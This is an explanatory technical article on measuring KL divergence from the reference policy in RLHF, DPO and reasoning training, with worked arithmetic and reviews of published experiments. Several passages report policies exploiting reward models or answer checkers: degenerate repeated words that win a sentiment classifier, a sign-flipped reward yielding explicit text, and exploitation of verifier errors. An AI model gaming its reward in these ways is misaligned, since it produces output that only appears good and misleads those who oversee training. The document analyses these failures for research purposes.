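# KL divergence from the reference policy during preference training

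## Preference training, the reference policy and ways of measuring drift

Preference training is a late stage of language model training that teaches the model to favour the responses people prefer. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, has been trained on worked examples to follow instructions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that preference training mostly changes the model's style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, and improves its abilities to a lesser extent.

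Preference training moves a model away from its starting point. Researchers measure this drift against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions, which here are words. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. The common advice is that this divergence should stay low and rise smoothly during training. Testing that advice requires knowing what a given KL curve shows, because papers plot at least three different quantities as "KL", including one that can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence.

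### Probabilities, pairs and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. One of the tokens marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

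$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the policy, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. The product of many token probabilities is usually tiny. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about one in $10^{60}$, or a log probability of about −139. Researchers therefore compare models using log probabilities, which are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

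Preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two responses, and a person (or another model standing in for one) has picked the better response. The preferred response is called the winning response, $y_w$, and the rejected one the losing response, $y_l$. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

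To turn choices into something a training procedure can use, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

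Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In the classical procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a separate network called the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A preference pair therefore shows only which response is better, and the preferred one may still be poor.

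### Why training keeps a frozen copy

Once there is a reward model, the policy can be trained to maximize its score, but the reward model is only an estimate from a finite set of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for holding the policy near its starting point. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text that people compared, which in the standard procedure was written by the starting model. Unrestrained training also tends to collapse the policy onto a few high-scoring answers. Zhao adds that such answers may score highly only because they exploit errors in the reward model.

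The reference policy is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Engineers keep an unchanged copy of this model as the reference and train the original. The two are identical before preference training starts, so the KL divergence between them is zero.

### KL divergence in both directions

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

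$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio, which is the log probability of a response under the policy minus its log probability under the reference. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, weighted by how often the policy produces each response.

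A vocabulary of three tokens and a response of one token are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the reference assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and after training the policy assigns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The log-ratios are +0.34 for the first token, −0.41 for the second and −0.69 for the third. Weighted by the policy's probabilities they give

$$0.7 \times 0.34 - 0.2 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 0.69 \approx 0.085 \text{ nats}.$$

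The average is positive even though two of the three log-ratios are negative. The average log-ratio under the policy's own probabilities is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Exchanging the roles gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which weights by the reference's probabilities and inverts each ratio. Its value here is about 0.092 nats. The two directions nearly agree for small movements like this one, but they can differ greatly for larger ones. If the policy drops the third token and shares its probability among the others in proportion, it assigns (0.625, 0.375, 0). The divergence of the policy from the reference is then only 0.22 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the reference still produces the third token a fifth of the time and the policy never does. Policy-first KL is large when the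 policy produces text that the reference hardly ever would, and reference-first KL is large when the policy has stopped producing text that the reference would. Because its value depends on the order, KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though people in the field often call it one.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

RLHF puts the policy-first divergence into the goal of training. For each prompt the policy should maximise

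$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the expected reward of the responses it writes minus a penalty for drift. The number $\beta$ sets the price of a nat.

This problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

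$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Everything except the reward and the log-ratio is the same for all responses to the prompt. The log-ratio must therefore equal $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and exponentiating yields

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

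where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. (The objective is concave in $\pi$, so this stationary point is the maximum.) The best policy is the reference reweighted: each response keeps its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response to which the reference gave probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards 0 and 1, then at $\beta = 1$ their weights are 1 and $e$, the optimal policy picks the better response 73 percent of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.11 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weights are 1 and $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, so the policy picks the better response almost always and the divergence is about 0.69 nats. This is very close to the maximum for this example, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, which a policy reaches by putting all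 its probability on one of the two responses. The maximum is far higher for real responses. A policy that wrote only the 200-token response from earlier, which has a log probability of −139 under the reference, would have a divergence of 139 nats on that prompt.

Nobody computes the optimum this way in practice, since it would mean listing every possible response. The formula is useful for what it implies about log-ratios. At the optimum,

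$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is never lower than the average reward of the responses that the reference writes. Any response with a below-average reward must therefore lose probability, including one that won its comparison. Suppose the reference writes three responses equally often, with rewards 0, 1 and 5, and the dataset happens to compare the two weaker ones. The winning response has reward 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy cuts its probability from 33 percent to under 2 percent, a log-ratio of −2.9, because the response with reward 5 takes nearly everything. So a fall in the probability of winning responses does not by itself show that training has gone wrong. Rafailov and colleagues use the same relation to build direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs with no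 separate reward model.

### Three quantities under one name

The penalised objective is defined over responses that the policy itself generates. Much preference training, including DPO, uses a fixed dataset, and measuring drift on the responses already in that dataset takes less compute than sampling new ones. This is why papers report different quantities as drift.

The measure of drift that takes the least compute is the mean log-ratio on winning responses. It takes each winning response in a dataset, subtracts its log probability under the reference from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences. The result depends only on the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text. In the three-token example, it is +0.34 if the winning token is the first and −0.41 if it is the second, even though the policy, the reference and the true divergence of 0.085 are the same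 in both cases.

What this average measures becomes clearer if one writes $w$ for the distribution from which the winning responses come. A line of algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim w}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w \,\|\, \pi).$$

The mean log-ratio is a difference between two divergences. It is positive when the policy has moved closer to the source of the winning responses and negative when it has moved further away, but its size does not directly measure how far the policy has moved. If the responses were sampled from the reference, the mean log-ratio would equal minus the reference-first KL, so it could never be positive. In the example it would be −0.092.

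A second approach still uses the winning responses as the text but compares the two models' full distributions. At each token, it computes the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary, then adds or averages these values. The total cannot be negative because each term is a KL divergence between two distributions. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) plots a measure of this kind, which it calls "sequential KL", along preferred and dispreferred responses. This measure puts the reference first, which is the reverse of the order in the penalised objective.

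The KL divergence in the training objective is the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference over responses the policy writes. Papers that measure this same quantity can still report different values because they use different estimators. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared several estimators on GPT-2, a small language model they trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts. Plain averaging of log-ratios gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one sample per prompt. This method can produce negative estimates, although the true KL is never negative. Their own estimator replaces the log-ratio of each sampled token with the full-vocabulary KL at that position, so it cannot go below zero. It also gave 6.76, with a standard deviation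 of 0.11. A popular estimator by the researcher John Schulman adds a correction term that also keeps every estimate non-negative. It gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because the correction term becomes numerically unstable on some prompts.

| Quantity | Text it runs along | Can it be negative? | Probabilities needed at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio on winning responses | Winning responses from a dataset | Yes | The one token in the text |
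| Full-vocabulary KL along winning responses | Winning responses from a dataset | No | The whole vocabulary |
| KL on sampled responses | Responses the policy writes | The true value no, a simple estimate yes | The one token for the simple estimate, the whole vocabulary for the steadier one |

The estimator needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but a language model already computes these at every position. Amini and colleagues show that their estimator leaves the order of the running time unchanged.

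Full-vocabulary KL along winning responses is closely related to KL on sampled responses. The divergence between the policy and the reference over whole responses equals the expected sum of next-token divergences along text that the policy writes. Summing next-token divergences along text from a dataset instead measures the policy's behaviour in contexts it might rarely produce. For example, a policy that now opens every answer with an apology may behave just like the reference when it is halfway through a dataset answer that has no apology, so the dataset measure gives little weight to the change.

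Papers may report divergence per token or per response. If the next-token divergence is 0.085 nats at every position of a 200-token response, the per-response divergence is 17 nats. The per-response figure also rises if the policy simply writes longer answers. Dividing by length removes that effect, but the result no longer corresponds to the penalty in the objective, which applies to whole responses.

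Labels on published plots often leave these questions open. For example, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report in *SimPO* a KL divergence measured on winning responses from a held-out set. This could mean either the mean log-ratio or the full-vocabulary measure.

### A KL divergence of minus two

*Adversarial DPO* (Kim and Lee, May 2024) proposed a variant of DPO for making dialogue models less toxic. The method uses a special control token to make the model write a deliberately toxic response for each preference pair, then trains the policy away from that response. To monitor training, Kim and Lee tracked "chosen KL", which they write as the KL divergence between policy and reference on the chosen (winning) responses. They report −2.0 for ordinary DPO and 0.06 for their own method, and give a range of −2 to 1 for their best-performing models.

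Neither a KL divergence nor the full-vocabulary measure can be negative, so neither can equal −2.0. Sampling error could push an estimate on sampled responses below zero, but Kim and Lee measured along winning responses from their dataset, so they must have plotted a mean log-ratio. Their commentary fits that reading. They call a higher chosen KL desirable because it indicates that the policy is more likely to generate the chosen responses, but warn against extremely high values because of labelling errors and over-optimisation (the stage at which more training on the preference signal makes real quality worse). A higher log-ratio does indicate that the chosen responses have become more likely, but a higher KL divergence would be an odd goal, since it means only that the policy has moved further from the reference, in whatever direction.

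Read as a log-ratio, −2.0 means that DPO training left the typical winning response with about 14 percent of its probability under the reference. (This assumes the figure is per response, as the formula suggests, since nothing in it divides by length. A per-token figure would mean a cut to 14 percent at every position, a far more drastic change.) Such a fall can occur even when training on the pairs succeeds, because DPO can lower the probabilities of the winning and losing responses together, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains. The paper illustrates the loss with a reference that gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If the policy moves from there to 0.3 and 0.01, the winning response has a log-ratio of −0.29 and the losing one −2.30. The gap between them, which DPO trains on, has widened by two nats, as intended, but 19 percentage points of probability have gone to other responses.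 The source of the data may have contributed here too. Kim and Lee had their own fine-tuned model write the pairs, at sampling temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, and text sampled from the reference has a negative average log-ratio unless the selection of winners offsets it.

The recommended range deserves little weight as a target. Kim and Lee trained each model once, with a single random seed. The two headline values also come from runs that differ in more than the loss. DPO ran for two epochs with a $\beta$ of 0.9, and the adversarial variant ran for four epochs with a $\beta$ of 0.3. The two runs also started from differently fine-tuned models, so they had different reference policies.

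The 0.06 for the adversarial variant means that winning responses ended up about as likely as before, not that the policy stayed close to its reference, because the rest of the distribution is free to move. In the three-token example, if the first token is the winning one and the policy shifts from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), the log-ratio on the winning token is zero. The KL divergence, however, is 0.28 nats, more than three times the 0.085 nats of the policy that raised the same token to 0.7.

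## Online training with a KL penalty and without one

In online training, the policy learns from responses it generates. At each step, the training program samples responses to a batch of prompts, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Because the responses come from the policy itself, the program can penalize each one for drift from the reference policy.

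### The penalty inside the reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the form of the penalty that RLHF still uses. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They took the KL constraint from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For each sampled response, they replaced the reward model's score $r$ with

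$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

At a $\beta$ of 0.05, a response with a log-ratio of 10 loses 0.5 from its score, while one with a negative log-ratio gains a little. The average penalty over the policy's own responses is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so maximising the average of $R$ is the same as maximising the penalised objective. $R$ changes as the policy changes, but this adds only $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$ to the gradient, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The program can therefore treat the penalty as part of an ordinary reward.

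Most implementations penalise each token by its share of the log-ratio and usually add the reward model's score at the end of the response (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is equivalent to a single penalty on the whole response, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The penalty keeps the output varied and within the reward model's range. In the story tasks, raters judged only style, and the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it and rewarded positive sentiment, the policy wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily", which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97 percent likely to be positive. The output was still gibberish when they tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its output unpredictable.

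A coding error showed that a policy can stay fluent while being trained towards the wrong goal. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the KL penalty still pulled the policy towards natural text. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the policy learned to write only that, however the story began.

A fixed $\beta$ does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore used a controller that adjusts $\beta$ to reach a chosen divergence:

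$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

$\beta$ rises when the divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. Each adjustment changes $\beta$ by at most 2 percent, so 35 adjustments can double it. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were about 24 tokens long, so these targets come to roughly 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. A steady KL curve from such a run mostly reflects the target its engineers chose, so it is weak evidence that the training went well.

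*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used the same kind of control with a cut-off. It searched over starting KL coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because high KL values had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

### An entropy bonus in place of the reference

The penalty requires a second model in memory and a second set of probabilities for every response. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus, which needs no reference policy, could do the same job. (They were prompted by a derivation of their own, in which SimPO is the offline counterpart of entropy-regularised training.)

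They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The algorithm was RLOO, which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. In the runs with a KL penalty, $\beta$ was 0.05 and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $10^{-6}$. In the entropy runs the reward was

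$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Log probabilities are negative, so the second term is a bonus, which is largest for responses the policy gives low probability. Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps the bonus from growing just because a response is longer. Çağatan and Akgün tried six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged the resulting summaries against those in the dataset.

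| Model | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, $10^{-7}$ | Entropy bonus, $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable | Not reported |
| 2.8B | Stable | Over-optimised | Over-optimised | Over-optimised |
| 6.9B | Stable | Over-optimised | Stable | Not reported |

At 2.8B, every entropy bonus coefficient failed at both of the lower learning rates, and no run beat its starting model. The KL penalty worked at that scale with a learning rate 10 to 20 times higher. The 1B runs at $10^{-7}$ improved on their starting model, but a run without the entropy bonus did about as well, so the bonus was not the reason. The bonus shrank over training in the stable 1B runs and grew in the over-optimised ones.

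In a well-tuned run with the penalty, divergence from the reference grew at first and then increased slowly. Under the entropy bonus, it rose roughly linearly at 1B and 6.9B, without immediate collapse. At 2.8B, similar KL values came with severe over-optimisation. The 6.9B run with a KL penalty stayed stable on a small KL budget. These results support the advice about a slow rise better than any particular ceiling, because similar divergence accompanied failure in one model but not in another.

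Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between each policy and the one just before it. With the KL penalty, this divergence stayed bounded even in runs with a weaker penalty that later over-optimised, so a bounded divergence between successive policies does not rule out over-optimisation. With the entropy bonus, the divergence grew during training despite the lower learning rates, including in runs that looked well behaved early on.

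Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, uses clipping to discourage large steps. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, 0.2 by default, in one round of updates. Çağatan and Akgün reduced this fraction to $10^{-4}$ for the 2.8B model, and the steps still grew until the run over-optimised. Clipping does not forbid large changes, and because it compares the policy with its own recent version, it does not stop small steps from adding up in one direction.

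### Where the restoring force comes from

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens as the policy drifts from the reference. Suppose that early in training the policy generates a 40-token summary with a log probability of −40 under both the policy and the reference. Later it generates another summary of the same length, with a log probability of −40 under the policy and −90 under the reference. The KL penalty at their $\beta$ of 0.05 has risen from zero to 2.5. The entropy bonus at a coefficient of 0.5 is 0.5 for both summaries, because it does not depend on the reference.

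*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a formal version of this pull in a simplified model where every answer is either good or bad. If $\ell$ is the policy's log-odds between the two kinds and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference's, the penalty contributes

$$\dot{\ell} = -\beta\,(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is the equation of a spring with no momentum. Twice the distance gives twice the pull. Suppose now that the reward favours one kind of answer by a constant amount $\Delta$. In the same model this adds $\Delta$ to the right-hand side, and a policy that starts at the reference follows

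$$\ell(t) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{\Delta}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right).$$

The log-odds move quickly at first, slow down as the pull of the KL penalty grows, and settle $\Delta/\beta$ away from their reference value, which is the optimum of the penalised objective. A healthy KL curve has a similar shape, although real training has noisy updates and far more than two kinds of answer.

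The claim that an entropy bonus has no restoring force needs a small correction. For any prompt, the KL penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)],$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. The first part is an entropy bonus and the second rewards text that is likely under the reference. Removing the second part is the same as using a reference that treats all responses alike, which is how Brown and colleagues describe entropy regularisation. An entropy bonus therefore does pull the policy back, but towards random text. It resists collapse onto a few answers and offers no resistance to a drift away from fluent language, which fits the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got.

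To test whether the entropy bonus was at fault, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that lower entropy increased the reward. At 1B and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where all the entropy-bonus runs had failed, training was stable with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. The 0.05 run had a bounded KL and win rates competitive with those under the KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and values of 0.2 or more stalled training. At 2.8B, no coefficient gave a stable improvement. Small coefficients stalled training and larger ones led to over-optimisation, the reverse of the 1B pattern. The 1B result is good evidence that the entropy bonus contributed to the failure at that scale, but the bonus cannot fully explain the failure at 2.8B, where training failed with either sign.

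The two sets of runs also differ in how strongly they regularise. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, and at that length even the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, is equivalent to about 0.009 per nat of log probability. The KL penalty's coefficient was 0.05 per nat. Since runs with a weakened KL penalty could also over-optimise, some of the contrast may be due to the strength of the term rather than its kind. A KL penalty of about 0.009 would allow a closer comparison.

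Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with a single random seed, on one task, with a language model as judge, though they note that their main claims rest on training measurements and not on the judge. They also tried a dataset of dialogues but could not reproduce the standard DPO results on it. Noise is a concern at this scale. When Brown and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on the same summarisation task with a range of KL coefficients, reward did not rise consistently with KL, which they attributed to training noise. Unlucky seeds are unlikely to explain why all twelve runs at 2.8B failed. But those runs presumably shared a reward model, and an unusually exploitable one could have made them all fail while a run held close to the reference did not.

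### Reasoning training without the penalty

Since 2025 several groups have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason. In this training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works through a mathematics or programming problem in a long chain of thought, and a program checks the answer. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like RLOO, scores each response against others to the same prompt. GRPO's original version included a KL penalty.

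*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. RLHF, by contrast, aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. This weakens one of the original reasons for the penalty, since the policy has no learned reward model to exploit. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the term, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) still sets $\beta$ to zero, citing the same line of work.

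Some drift is necessary, but whether all of it is useful is an empirical question. *APO* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty on a model that reasons about both images and text. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, the model without the penalty learned faster and scored higher at most steps, but its performance began to fall later in training while the penalised model kept improving. The case for dropping the penalty would therefore have looked clearer on this benchmark in a shorter experiment. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout training.

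In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) respond to DAPO's case for removing the KL penalty. They argue that this case often applies to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which could already write coherent chains of thought, and kept a penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.0001.

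In their comparison, GRPO without a penalty suffered a sharp early drop in entropy. The model's responses became so similar that it learned little from comparing them. The small penalty reduced the problem, but so did a looser form of clipping taken from DAPO and an entropy bonus that switched on and off to hold a target level, so the comparison does not show that the penalty is necessary. Entropy fell in these failing runs but rose in the failing Pythia runs. The KL penalty can resist both changes because one of its two parts rewards entropy and the other penalises text that the reference would rarely write.

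### Resetting the reference

Liu and colleagues agree with DAPO that a fixed reference can hinder training. Over time, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank. They therefore replace the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, which brings the KL term back to near zero. They also restart the optimiser, which clears its running averages of past gradients.

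The formula for the optimal policy shows what this does to the constraint. A first stage run to its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to normalisation. If that policy becomes the new reference and a second stage also reaches its optimum, the total factor is $\exp(2r/\beta)$. After $n$ stages it is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

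which is the optimum for a single stage with the penalty cut to $\beta/n$. Real stages stop short of their optima, but repeated resets still loosen the tie to the original model. They also change how a KL plot reads. The curve falls to zero at each reset although the policy has not moved, and afterwards it measures distance from the latest copy.

The evidence that resets help comes from a sequence of eight training runs. When Liu and colleagues extended the first run, scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset, with the setup otherwise unchanged, validation scores kept improving. Other resets followed stalled progress and a sudden spike in KL divergence. Later runs often included other changes too, such as new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, or more samples per problem. Even the first reset both replaced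 the reference and restarted the optimiser, so either change could have contributed as much to the recovery as the other. Restarting only the optimiser would separate their effects.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests that the size of the penalty matters more than whether there is one. It compared GRPO with versions penalised for diverging from the starting model. A $\beta$ of 0.001 left the model's own problem-solving ability intact, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 lowered it by more than five percentage points. The smaller penalty also did not improve a weaker model's ability to take over a half-finished solution, which is the paper's main subject.

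A policy can still exploit rewards when a program that checks answers replaces the reward model, because the program can make mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how far a KL penalty protects against this. The penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not influence the direction of the change. It guarantees that exploitation stays rare only if exploitation is rare under the reference policy and the divergence stays small.

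Even a fairly small KL divergence can allow a policy to exploit a flaw far more often than the reference does. Suppose the reference exploits some flaw in 1 percent of its responses. A policy that keeps only those responses, in their original proportions, exploits the flaw every time, and its KL divergence from the reference is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Both KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues set for their story tasks were higher. Their summarisation models, trained with a fixed penalty, showed a comparable shift. The starting model sometimes copied sentences from the source, and raters tended to prefer summaries that did. After training, the models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles.

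## DPO: a reference inside the loss but no penalty on what the model writes

DPO starts from the same penalised objective as online RLHF but trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. It never samples from the policy, so it cannot penalise drift on the responses the policy generates. A policy trained on a real dataset can fit its pairs well and still end up far from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the common view that DPO includes the KL constraint implicitly because the reference policy appears in its loss, but this assumes an ideal policy fitted to unlimited data on every possible response.

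### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy's log-ratios to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Write $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the log-ratios of the winning and losing responses. Then

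$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big(\beta\Delta_w + \beta \log Z(x)\big) - \big(\beta\Delta_l + \beta \log Z(x)\big) = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l).$$

The last step is to put the policy in training in place of the optimal one and make the recorded choices as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big].$$

The policy also serves as a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio as its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can represent any Bradley–Terry reward up to a constant for each prompt.

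The cancellation makes DPO practical, but it also removes $Z(x)$, the only term that involved all the responses to a prompt. Without it, the loss for a pair depends only on the probabilities of the two responses.

### What beta does

In RLHF, $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of drift, while in DPO it converts a gap between log-ratios into a predicted preference. For the policy to give a pair a preference probability of 0.9, $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ must equal $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. The two log-ratios must therefore differ by about 22 nats at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and by about 220 at 0.01. If both responses have 300 tokens, that is 0.07 or 0.73 nats per token. On average, the ratio of the winner's per-token probability to the loser's rises about 8 percent above its reference value at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and roughly doubles at 0.01.

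With a lower $\beta$, the policy must therefore move further from the reference to achieve the same fit, but $\beta$ does not set where training stops. If many raters compare a pair and nine in ten choose the same response, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of about 22 nats (for $\beta = 0.1$). Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

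The gradient shows what $\beta$ does in that case:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight that starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Once the gap reaches 22 nats, the weight is 0.10 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 but still 0.45 at a $\beta$ of 0.01. So at a low $\beta$, training keeps widening gaps that it would have nearly stopped widening at a higher one. How far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

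### Winning responses can lose probability

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose the winning response's log-probability rises 11 nats above its reference value and the losing response's falls 11 nats below. The gap is 22 nats, and the winner is about 60,000 times more likely than under the reference. If the winner instead falls by 30 nats and the loser by 52, the gap is again 22, so the loss and the gradient weight are the same, even though the winner has kept only about a ten-trillionth of its reference probability.

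Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the second kind of outcome, in which the loss and the average log probability of the winning responses both fall during training. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the winning ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The loss allows the winning response's probability to fall, but the reason it does fall must involve parameters that responses share. If every response had its own adjustable score, a gradient step on a single pair would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the winner's probability would always rise.

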